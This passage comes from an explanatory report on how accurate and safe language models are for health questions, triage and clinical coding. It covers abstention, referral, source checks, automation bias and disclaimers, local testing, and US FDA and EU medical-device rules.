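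### OpenAI's figures from ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reports more favourable results. OpenAI estimates that 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. It had physicians write replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians then compared these with replies from several models, reviewing 3,500 replies in all. They rated the replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, above the physicians' replies on every criterion, including accuracy and completeness. The model's replies also missed fewer warning signs and necessary referrals.

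OpenAI also monitors real conversations automatically. Over two months, the share of health replies with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71%, but the company did not publish the starting or final share. A fall from 5% would leave about 1.5%, and a fall from 0.5% would leave about 0.15%, which is still about 1.5 million flagged replies per billion. OpenAI also did not report how many problems the monitor misses or how many of its flags are wrong. The release of GPT-5.5 Instant in May coincided with the fall and may plausibly have caused it, but a change in what people asked could also have contributed.

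OpenAI's results are compatible with those of Wu and colleagues. The monitor checks for factual problems, whereas most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, which can occur without any false statement. The 71% fall in false statements may therefore not reflect an equal fall in dangerous advice.

The comparison with physicians covered omissions, but it measured which replies were better rather than how many were safe. A model can outperform most doctors and still make a potentially severe error in one case out of thirty. The leading models in NOHARM also outscored generalist physicians, which is consistent with OpenAI's ranking. OpenAI's conversations came from the range of things people ask ChatGPT, while NOHARM used cases in which a doctor had already sought help.

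OpenAI chose the conversations and the criteria for its own product, so an outside replication would be valuable. It also uses its own two benchmarks, HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, which grade replies to realistic health conversations against criteria written by physicians. These criteria cover completeness and advice to seek care, so they can detect omissions that a factual monitor would miss. None of these measures tracks what happened to the person who asked.

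### A poisoning and a lawsuit

Case reports follow a person to an outcome but rarely establish what the chatbot contributed. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He at first told staff that he took no medicines or supplements. Blood tests showed an apparent chloride level of 126, well above the normal maximum of 108.

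A man who was worried about the effects of table salt (sodium chloride) consulted ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet. For three months, he replaced salt with sodium bromide bought online. He developed paranoia and hallucinations. He had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common in the early twentieth century and is now rare.

The three authors had no access to the conversation and could not verify what ChatGPT had told the man, as BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* also reports. ChatGPT may have recommended bromide as food, or it may have correctly named bromide as a substitute for chloride in some other use, such as cleaning, and the man may have applied this to his diet. These failures would need different remedies. The case shows that someone can be seriously harmed after consulting a chatbot, but not that the chatbot made a false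 statement. In Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, OpenAI pointed to its terms, which state that its services are not for diagnosing or treating health conditions.

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 22 July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before he had a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. He accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and putting profit above public safety, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. OpenAI says the chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals. KYMA's *Florida man sues OpenAI after ChatGPT's guidance lands him in the hospital* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-4o, and Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT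 Health Advice* adds that the alleged advice often came with spiritual guidance.

These are only allegations. If records of the conversations survive, they could show what ChatGPT generated, which can no longer be established in the bromide case. The court would still have to decide whether Winters would have gone to hospital sooner if he hadn't used ChatGPT. People also delay treatment after reading websites or talking to friends, and with only one man's history, there is no control group for comparison.

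### What carries over to triage and coding tools

A tool that ranks patients' messages for a nurse also depends on what patients write. Incomplete first messages were common in the British experiment, and a tool that sorts each message once, without asking questions, would miss the symptoms that seven of those participants mentioned only later. Developers of such tools should therefore test them on real first messages. A coding tool that offers a clerk five possible codes creates the same difficulty as a chatbot that makes several suggestions, because the user has to choose among them. A tool that assigns a single label avoids this difficulty.

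Wu and colleagues' variants are also relevant to classifiers, because coding and triage tools process the same kind of text. Every model performed worse when the researchers changed details that should have made no difference. Their overall omission rate is less relevant, because a tool that only assigns urgency is not supposed to recommend tests or counselling. The bromide case mainly concerns open conversation. A tool limited to a fixed list of labels cannot suggest a substitute for salt, though it could still rate the poisoned man's message as routine.

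AI Consult's colours are a classification, so Penda's data are direct evidence about labels in a working clinic. Korom and colleagues compared the last colour the tool showed, or the colour it would have shown, with the physicians' ratings of the notes.

| Last colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

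The colours separate riskier visits from safer ones. But about a third of the visits with a green light for treatment contained a treatment error, so a clinician who took green as approval would often be wrong. The colours did not help with the choice of diagnostic tests, where the error rate was about 30% for every colour. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, which probably makes the colours look less accurate than they are.

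A model can also flag a patient correctly but give the wrong advice. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested a model on real British patients' records. The model flagged every patient who had a problem with their medicines and correctly cleared 83% of those who did not. Yet it identified all the problems and the right responses to them in only 47% of patients. Most failures came from misjudging the patient's circumstances, not from gaps in its knowledge of drugs. A pharmacist could use the flags alone as a sensitive screening tool, but would often make mistakes by following the model's recommendations.

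The finding from Nigeria applies to almost any tool that reads clinical notes. A hospital that checks its coding tool against the same notes cannot discover a diagnosis that the clinician never recorded. Checking a sample against laboratory results or a second examination would reveal some of these missing diagnoses.

Penda also ran AI Consult silently for the clinicians who did not have access, recording its warnings without showing them. In one of those visits, the hidden tool flagged that a young adult with chest pain needed closer heart and lung checks. The patient later died. Reviewers judged that the warnings might have prevented the error in care if the clinician had seen and followed them. A clinic can also run a triage tool silently to compare the tool's labels with patients' outcomes, but it would need a rule for what to do when the hidden tool flags an emergency.

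## Tests of safeguards: abstention, source checks, human review and disclaimers

A clinic can learn how often its triage tool is wrong by running it silently, but it still needs a way to stop wrong labels from reaching patients. Most safeguards address only one kind of error, so a tool can pass one check every time and still mislabel people.

### Fixed lists of labels

Restricting a model to a fixed list of codes prevents invented codes, but the model can still choose a real code for the wrong disease, as the coding tests showed. A program can reject codes that are not on the official list after the model writes them, or block them while the model is generating them. *Hybrid-Code v2* (2025) describes a coding system with such a check, and "zero-hallucination" in its title refers only to the absence of invented codes.

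The program also has to use the right list. When Born and colleagues had models supply SNOMED CT codes from memory, about 4% of the distinct codes were real but retired. Others came from extensions belonging to particular organisations, such as the British health service and the American company Kaiser Permanente. GPT-5.2 sometimes gave codes from LOINC, a separate vocabulary for laboratory tests. A program that checks only a code's form would pass the retired codes, because they follow the numbering rules, but it would catch most invented ones. Every SNOMED CT code ends in a check digit calculated from the other digits, and nearly all the malformed codes had the wrong one.

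If the software rejects a code and makes the model try again until it produces a listed one, an obvious error may become a plausible one. Passing the note to a human coder is safer. All three models invented the most codes for short blood test abbreviations, such as MCV and RDW, so a developer could handle many of these with a small lookup table instead of a language model.

The list should also let the model choose nothing. In *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025), the first version of the Brazilian study of primary-care codes, de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues let models return an empty answer when no search result fitted. With 100 search results instead of ten, the best models did slightly better, but the F1 of one very small model fell from 0.51 to 0.13.

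*Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* proposes a further check for codes that are nearly right. After the model generates a code, the software adds related codes from the official hierarchy, and the check compares them all with the note. This can correct a wrong code from the right family, but it won't help if the model has misinterpreted the note.

### Estimating whether a label is right

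Abstention deals with labels that are valid but wrong. To abstain on the right items, a tool needs a score that tends to be lower when its label is wrong. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 ways of producing such a score in medical consultations, most of which belong to a few families.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model writes a figure, such as 80% | The figure is often too high |
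| Token probability | The developer reads the probability that the model gave to its answer | Some suppliers do not release it, and post-training can distort it |
| Agreement | The model answers several times and the software counts matching answers | It misses errors that the model repeats |
| Semantic entropy | The software groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are | It also misses repeated errors |
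| Conformal prediction | Labelled local examples turn the model's scores into a set of possible labels | The guarantee is an average, and holds only for similar cases |

Stated confidence is the easiest to use because it works with any model and staff can read it. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) describes it as poorly calibrated without further training. It may still be better than token probability for assistants trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which stated confidence had up to 50% less calibration error than token probabilities in such models.

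Semantic entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers with meaning i. It is zero if ten answers all mean the same thing and 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings. Grouping answers by meaning matters for free text, where "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" should count as one answer. With a fixed list of labels, no grouping is needed, and semantic entropy only measures how the answers are split among the labels.

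Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree doesn't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, medical exam questions from MedQA eight times each. All eight answers agreed from the start on 746 questions, and on 100 of these (13.4%) they were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Stronger models would make fewer such mistakes, but checking for agreement could not identify those that remained.

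Wang and colleagues therefore examined the reasons given for unanimous answers, expecting reasons based on real knowledge to support one another. They also searched for evidence against each answer and had the model answer again after reading it. Between 14.0% and 26.5% of wrong unanimous answers changed, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones, so most wrong answers remained.

Using both signals, the system answered about 55% of the unanimous questions, with an error rate of 9.0%. At these rates, it would decline to answer about 330 of all 746 questions and avoid about 63 errors, so roughly four out of five declined answers would have been right. The method guarantees, with a chosen level of confidence, that the error rate among answered questions stays below a set limit (15% in this test). But the proof assumes that later questions come from the same distribution as those used to set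 the threshold. That assumption would fail if, for example, a clinic started receiving messages in a new language.

Conformal prediction depends on a similar assumption. The developer runs the model on local messages with known labels and gives each message a score equal to 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct label. For a 90% guarantee, the developer finds the value q for which about 90% of these scores are q or lower. The tool then gives each new message every label whose score is no higher than q. If q is 0.7, any label with a probability of at least 30% qualifies. A message the model rates 65% urgent, 33% soon and 2% routine gets both "urgent" and "soon", so the tool passes it to a nurse.

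On average, at least 90% of these sets will contain the correct label. But if only 2% of messages are urgent, the tool could leave "urgent" out of every set that needs it and still meet the 90% guarantee. The developer can prevent this by setting a separate threshold for urgent messages, which requires a good supply of real urgent messages.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, used conformal prediction to measure how uncertain models were about medical exam questions. They added an option to abstain to some questions and removed key facts from others. Most models became less certain and abstained more when they had the option. Removing facts needed for the answer had much less effect. This is worrying for a triage tool because patients often leave out the deciding symptom. Larger models and step-by-step prompts brought little improvement. There were exceptions,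 including GPT-4.1. The researchers could not test OpenAI's reasoning models because the company does not release their token probabilities. Still, adding a label such as "not enough information" takes little work, and developers can easily test whether it helps.

### When to refer an item to a person

A tool that estimates the probability p that an item is a true case has three choices. It can leave the item unflagged, which costs M if the item is a true case. It can flag the item, which costs F if this is a false alarm. Or it can refer the item to a person, which always costs R. If the reviewer is always right, the expected costs are

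leave unflagged: p × M

flag: (1 − p) × F

refer: R

Referral is the cheapest choice when R is below both of the other costs, which means

R/M < p < 1 − R/F

If a review carries a penalty of 1, a miss 100 and a false alarm 5, the tool should refer items with a probability between 1% and 80%, leave those below 1% unflagged and flag those above 80%. This rule can penalize a miss more than a false alarm, unlike the penalty of t/(1 − t) that Kalai and colleagues propose.

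The range depends on how often the reviewer makes mistakes. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses 10% of true cases, referral has an expected loss of 1 + 10p, since each dismissed case adds a loss of 100. The tool should then refer items only when p is between about 1.1% and 27%. Above 27%, accepting the flag has a lower expected loss than referral, because the reviewer might dismiss a true case.

The research group with 10,000 forum posts can use referral to reduce its false alarms. Its tool found 90 of the 100 true cases and raised 495 false alarms. Suppose the group refers the 1,000 posts with the least certain classifications. The split below is invented to show the arithmetic.

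| | Referred to a person | Left to the tool |
|---|---|---|
| True cases the tool flagged | 20 | 70 |
| True cases the tool missed | 8 | 2 |
| False alarms | 400 | 95 |
| Posts correctly left unflagged | 572 | 8,833 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 |

Among the posts left to the tool, 70 of 165 flags are correct, so the positive predictive value rises from 15% to about 42%. At the costs given above, the total falls from 3,475 to 1,675, of which 1,000 is for the reviews.

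If the tool's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the 1,000 referred posts would be like a random sample. On average they would contain 9 of the 90 found cases, 1 of the 10 missed cases and about 50 of the 495 false alarms. The positive predictive value of the remaining flags would still be about 15%, and total costs would rise to about 4,130, so the group would be better off referring no posts.

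Referring cases for human review can also be no better in practice than picking them at random if the cases are chosen badly. Chen, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*, simulated human review of diagnosis codes that PLM-ICD, an older type of classifier, had assigned to hospital admissions. They assumed that reviewers would correct every error in a fifth of the admissions, and measured the remaining errors with a score weighted by the money involved. Reviewing the admissions where the model was least confident cut this score by 19.7%, compared with 20.0% for random admissions. Reviewing those with the highest estimated financial risk cut it by 43.2%.

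The classifier's probabilities were well calibrated, so calibration alone does not make referral useful. One likely reason is that most of the 7,942 possible codes obviously do not apply to a given patient, and good calibration on those codes can provide little information about which admissions contain costly mistakes. Choosing admissions by confidence did slightly better than chance when reviewers checked half of them. Ranking by money also suits a billing department better than a clinic, which would want to rank by possible harm to patients.

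### Checking labels against their sources

A source check looks for statements that have no support. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes a test of five models on 1,200 medical questions. An automated checker compared each statement with the web pages the model cited. Four of the models often cited invalid web addresses. GPT-4 with web search avoided this, but up to 30% of its statements had no support in the pages it cited, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. It did worst on questions based on a Reddit forum, where only 30% of answers had full support.

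GPT-4 recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction. The page it cited covered only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use less energy. A reader who only checked that the link opened a page about defibrillators would not have noticed that the page didn't support the dose. GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones may do much better, but a real citation can still mislead in this way.

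The equivalent check for a classifier is to make it quote the record for each label. A simple program can then confirm that the quoted words appear in the right patient's notes, which would catch a code for smoking when no note mentions smoking. Deciding whether the words justify the label is harder. For example, "No sign of pneumonia" may be an accurate quotation, but it does not justify a code for pneumonia.

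*Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* describes errors by a model that searched hospital notes for patients who lived in care homes. Of the model's 21 false positives at the University of Maryland, six concerned retirement or independent-living facilities, and three concerned recommendations that a patient move to rehabilitation or assisted living. The model could have supported all nine wrong labels with accurate quotations from the notes.

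Past illnesses cause a similar problem in billing. Dai and colleagues found that giving their coding model the medical history improved its results more than adding any other section. But the coding rules allow a code for an earlier condition only if it affected the current admission, so a quotation proving that a patient once had cancer doesn't show that the hospital should code it.

Quotations also do little to prevent missed symptoms. The label "routine" depends on what a message does not contain, so no quoted passage can prove it. To catch a missed symptom, someone has to read the whole message or compare the label with what later happened to the patient.

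### Whether reviewers catch the errors

Referral and source checks both depend on people who can recognise a wrong answer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. The researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases for half the physicians. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically.

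Physicians given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given some flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Participants could choose whether to consult the advice, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% in both groups did. Because no group worked without AI, the gap includes the benefit of correct advice as well as the harm of wrong advice. Still, the training in this trial was not enough to make up for the errors.

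Wrong AI suggestions can also mislead radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong, which is probably a much higher error rate than a hospital would accept.

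Results look much better when the AI is usually right. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), adopting wrong AI output harmed pathologists' accuracy in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the model, which reads images, was wrong in only 120 observations, so about one in ten of its errors caused this harm. A hospital needs both figures, because the 0.2% could be much higher if the model did worse on the hospital's patients.

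*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that in 560 assessments of tissue samples with AI advice, experts abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong suggestion 38 times and corrected their own error 29 times. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger. Helsedirektoratet warns that staff will find occasional errors harder to catch as AI improves, since they will have fewer reasons to doubt it.

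Explanations do not reliably stop reviewers from accepting an AI's errors. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians, whose diagnoses were right less often, by 11.3 percentage points, when the AI they used was systematically biased. Adding explanations in the form of images did not significantly reduce this loss. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more when an answer is harder to verify, and junior staff and non-specialists are more likely to agree with wrong output. A coder should therefore be able to open the relevant part of the record with one click.

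Human review works well in some settings. *For the record* reports that it cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians who review their own dictation can compare the text with what they remember, which a coder reading a stranger's record cannot do. Omissions are still hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice something that is not on the page.

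In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way to direct reviewers' attention. They gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher, although the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

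The traffic light may work less well on natural errors, because the researchers inserted the test errors on purpose and three other models could probably recognise many of them. When several models share a misconception, the light could be green for a wrong answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of automation bias also varies with the task, the interface and how far people are accountable for the result. A hospital should therefore test its own reviewers, for example by inserting a few known errors into a practice queue and counting how many they catch.

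### Disclaimers

Models have largely stopped adding medical disclaimers to their answers. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) submitted 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included none.

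The starting figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and disclaimer rates varied widely between developers over the period. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, still included disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers. The researchers did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. They also used the developers' programming interfaces rather than the chat websites, so the figures exclude the fixed notice below ChatGPT's input box. Users may therefore see more warnings than the figures suggest.

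Disclaimers were also rare where they might matter most. Over the whole period, they appeared in 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment, but in only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of answers about drug safety and interactions. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is, but they did not test whether disclaimers change readers' behavior.

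Other evidence gives little reason to expect a general warning to help much. Twenty hours of training did not protect the physicians in Pakistan, so a standard one-sentence warning is unlikely to. In the American survey by Kelley and colleagues, people responded better to guidance on checking than to general warnings, though the survey measured opinions, not behaviour. The traffic-light trial suggests that a warning can help if it identifies which answer to doubt. But the physicians saw the light together with the benchmark figure, so the trial could not separate their effects.

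### Testing locally and deciding when to stop

A safeguard that works in one hospital may fail in another. The best language model in the study by Dai and colleagues had an F1 of 0.78 on records from the hospital that supplied its training data, 0.75 during a live trial there, and 0.62 at a second Taiwanese hospital, where clinicians organised their notes differently. The older classifier BERT did far worse, with its positive predictive value falling from 0.88 in the live trial to 0.14 at the second hospital. A supplier's results from elsewhere therefore cannot replace a test on a hospital's own records.

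The reviewers who write the answer key also make mistakes. When researchers tried the care-home model with a revised prompt at Johns Hopkins, 35 apparent false positives turned out to be human errors. Such errors should be corrected, but rechecking only the disagreements tends to make the model look better. Teams should also recheck a random sample of items where the model and reviewers agreed, since both may have been wrong.

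A local test should measure sensitivity, specificity, positive predictive value and the share of items referred, using the same prompt, label list and mix of messages as the live service. The team should report these separately for each language and for patient groups that differ in how they describe illness, such as children whose parents write for them. An overall figure can hide gaps like those Garg and Fetzer found between languages. If the developer used differential privacy in training, the team should also test rare diagnoses separately.

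Measuring a tool's performance on a small group of messages requires a large sample. If 2% of messages are urgent, 1,000 messages contain about 20 urgent ones. A tool that finds 18 of these has a measured sensitivity of 90%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. To include 100 urgent messages in each language, the team would need about 5,000 messages per language. If that is impossible, the team can collect extra urgent messages from past records to measure sensitivity and use ordinary messages to measure false alarms.

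Helsedirektoratet, summarising the American medical regulator's view, notes that nobody can test every possible prompt before launch. After launch, a team should rerun a fixed set of test cases whenever the supplier updates the model, someone edits the prompt or the official code list changes. A sudden change in the share of messages the tool flags is also a useful early warning, because the team can see it without knowing the correct labels.

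Reviewers who check only flagged items will never find a miss. They could also check a random sample of unflagged items, but misses may be too rare for this to work well. In the forum example, only 10 of 9,415 unflagged posts describe a side effect, so a random sample of 500 would include one less than half the time. For triage, a clinic can do better by looking up whether patients whose messages were labeled "routine" needed emergency care in the next few days.

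Staff may simply accept the tool's suggested labels, so the labels they confirm can't be used as an independent check on its accuracy. In the trial by Dai and colleagues, the share of records coded with AI help rose from 37% to 91% in three months, leaving fewer independently coded records for comparison. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision, and looking for cases where the clinician changed a right decision to a wrong one. A hospital could do this for a small random sample of records by hiding the tool's label until the reviewer has chosen one.

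The team should agree on when to stop using the tool before launching it, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away bad results. Suppose a clinic requires a sensitivity of at least 90% for urgent messages. A tool that just met this standard would miss seven or more of 30 urgent messages less than 3% of the time, so seven misses would be good grounds for switching it off. With monthly checks, chance alone would occasionally cause a needless stop, but for a triage tool this is usually less harmful than continuing to use one that misses too many urgent messages.

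However, the clinic should not wait for seven patients to come to harm before it acts. During the first months, a nurse can read every message regardless of its label, so the clinic can count the tool's misses without delaying care. One missed emergency should prompt an immediate investigation, and if all the misses are in one language, the clinic can stop using the tool for that language first. Staff must also be able to take over from the tool. Helsedirektoratet warns that people who leave a task to a model may lose the ability to do it themselves, so nurses should keep sorting some messages without it.

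## Legal duties when a classifier handles health information

A clinic can run all these checks voluntarily, but whether the law requires anyone to run them depends mainly on whether the tool is a medical device. That depends more on the purpose its maker markets it for than on the model inside it.

### How intended purpose draws the line

American, EU and British law all define a medical device largely by its intended purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives an example in *General Wellness* (2026), its guidance on low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle. The maker of software that tracks sleep, work and exercise can claim that tracking them may help people live well with anxiety. If the maker claims that the software helps treat an anxiety disorder, it is no longer a wellness product, even if nothing in the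 software has changed.

The FDA does not intend to check whether low-risk wellness products meet device rules, and it warns that being classed as one does not show that a product is safe or effective. A wellness product may suggest that seeing a health professional could help, but it may not name a disease, call a result abnormal or recommend treatment. A tool that ranks patients' symptoms for a nurse has a medical purpose, so it is unlikely to qualify for this exemption.

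The same reasoning applies to language models. A company that sells a model as a writing assistant has given it no medical purpose, but another company can make a medical device by building that model into a product for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A disclaimer doesn't settle whether a product is a medical device, because under EU law its instructions and sales material also count, and American regulators can consider its design and how the company distributes it.

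General chatbots are therefore hard to classify. The FDA holds that software giving medical recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device. Yet the trade news site MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the agency's purview. OpenAI's disclaimer of diagnosis and treatment supports the view that its chatbots fall outside that purview. That view is harder to defend for ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI offers specifically for health questions.

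### Which decision support the FDA leaves alone

A 2016 American law, the 21st Century Cures Act, removed some software from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains four conditions that software for health professionals must meet to qualify:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart trace.
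2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment and does not replace or direct their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The guidance is not binding, but the conditions come from the statute, and software that fails any of them does not qualify.

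The clinic's triage tool easily meets some of the conditions, because a registered nurse counts as a health professional and written symptoms count as medical information. But if a patient attaches a photograph of a rash and the tool analyses it, the photograph counts as a medical image and the tool fails the first condition.

In the FDA's view, software for time-critical decisions fails the fourth condition because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. The agency's examples of devices include software that detects stroke or sepsis from medical information and alerts a clinician. A tool meant to find patients with chest pain is therefore probably a device, but one that only separates repeat prescription requests from appointment requests probably isn't.

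Messages about long-standing complaints fall between these cases. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single care pathway for a professional to review. It does intend to regulate the same function for acute back pain after an injury. An inbox contains both kinds of message, and the tool has to process each one before anyone knows which kind it is.

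The back pain example reflects a change made in January 2026. The FDA no longer enforces device rules against software for recommending a single option when only that option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the chairman of a Senate committee, thought it imposed conditions that the statute did not, according to the law firm Covington in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Another law firm, Honigman, found the new guidance somewhat more flexible but not a wholesale revision in *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies*.

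The hospital's coding tool has a separate exemption because the Cures Act also excludes software for administrative support, including billing. That exemption would not cover an added function that alerts doctors to diagnoses they may have missed. The FDA assesses each function separately, so one product can contain both device and non-device software.

The research group's forum tool is not a device because it counts side effects and makes no recommendation about any patient's care. If it began replying to posts with advice to stop taking a drug, it would be making recommendations to patients and would meet the definition of a device.

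### What a clinician must be able to review

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended users and patients, the information the tool needs, and the required quality of that information. It should also describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the tool, with enough detail about the data for clinicians to judge whether the data represent their own patients. For each patient, the output should include the relevant facts and flag missing or unexpected data. Developers may choose another approach if it still allows independent review.

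Two FDA examples show that what a tool discloses can determine whether it is regulated as a device. Both tools search a database of clinical studies and rank approved treatments for a patient. The first, for cancer drugs, gives the clinician the full study reports, summarises how strong each study is and identifies those that best match the patient, so it can stay outside the device rules. The second, for depression, is a device because it provides neither the full reports nor the best-matching studies.

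A large training set cannot replace information about how a tool was validated and how it reached its recommendation. For example, one tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It is still a medical device because the clinician cannot see which inputs it used, whether the validation data were independent, or which factors influenced the recommendation.

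A tool built on a large language model may have difficulty meeting this standard. Its developer can show which sentences in a message the model received, but may know little about the text the supplier used for pretraining. A clinician also cannot rely on the reasons the model generates for its labels. A triage tool that applies a published protocol and shows which criteria a message met would be easier to review.

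The condition also concerns whether clinicians can check a recommendation, not whether they do. The FDA cites automation bias as a reason to treat urgent decisions more strictly, but trials have found that physicians accept wrong advice even on written cases that involve no emergency.

### The FDA's plans for generative AI and mental health

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. On 18 August the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on how it might evaluate generative AI devices. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

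*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes judging risk on two scales. The first runs from software that only informs, through software that directs an action or acts under supervision, to software that is fully autonomous. The second measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Software that ranks messages would sit fairly low on the first scale but could be high on the second.

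Before selling the device, a developer would test it on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in clinical settings. Possible methods include running it on past patients' records and "shadow deployment", the kind of silent running that Penda Health used in Kenya. Lenz thinks the methods are reasonable but notes that the paper does not explain how developers should set the requirements for a device whose outputs vary.

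According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the device maker would have to evaluate the finished product, not just the model inside it. Model suppliers could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information for device makers to rely on. The agency also asked how device makers could detect and respond to a supplier's updates. The discussion paper does not settle which generative AI functions are devices, and Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years.

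The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz writes that the agency has suggested this before but has been reluctant to do it.

Mental health has had more attention. In November 2025 an FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI devices intended to diagnose or treat psychiatric conditions. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair said the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools, which many people use. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatments, and MedTech Dive described it in September as still in development.

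A pilot programme called TEMPO lets selected companies ask the FDA not to enforce some requirements, including authorisation before sale, while they collect data on how their devices perform. One participant is Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that a clinician remains responsible for each patient.

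None of this creates a general rule for software that looks for suicidal messages. A tool that alerts a clinic's staff to a patient in immediate danger supports a time-critical decision, so it is probably a device under the existing guidance. It is much less clear whether the crisis-line banner in a general chatbot is one.

### The European Union's two sets of rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers software whose manufacturer intends it for diagnosis, prediction, treatment and similar purposes. It has no exemption like the American one for recommendations that a clinician can review. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled, under the previous law, that software using a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses was a medical device. The FDA, by contrast, lists drug-interaction alerts among its examples of non-device software.

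Classification Rule 11 then sets the level of scrutiny. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a decision could seriously worsen someone's health or lead to surgery, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent certifier called a notified body must assess the manufacturer's work.

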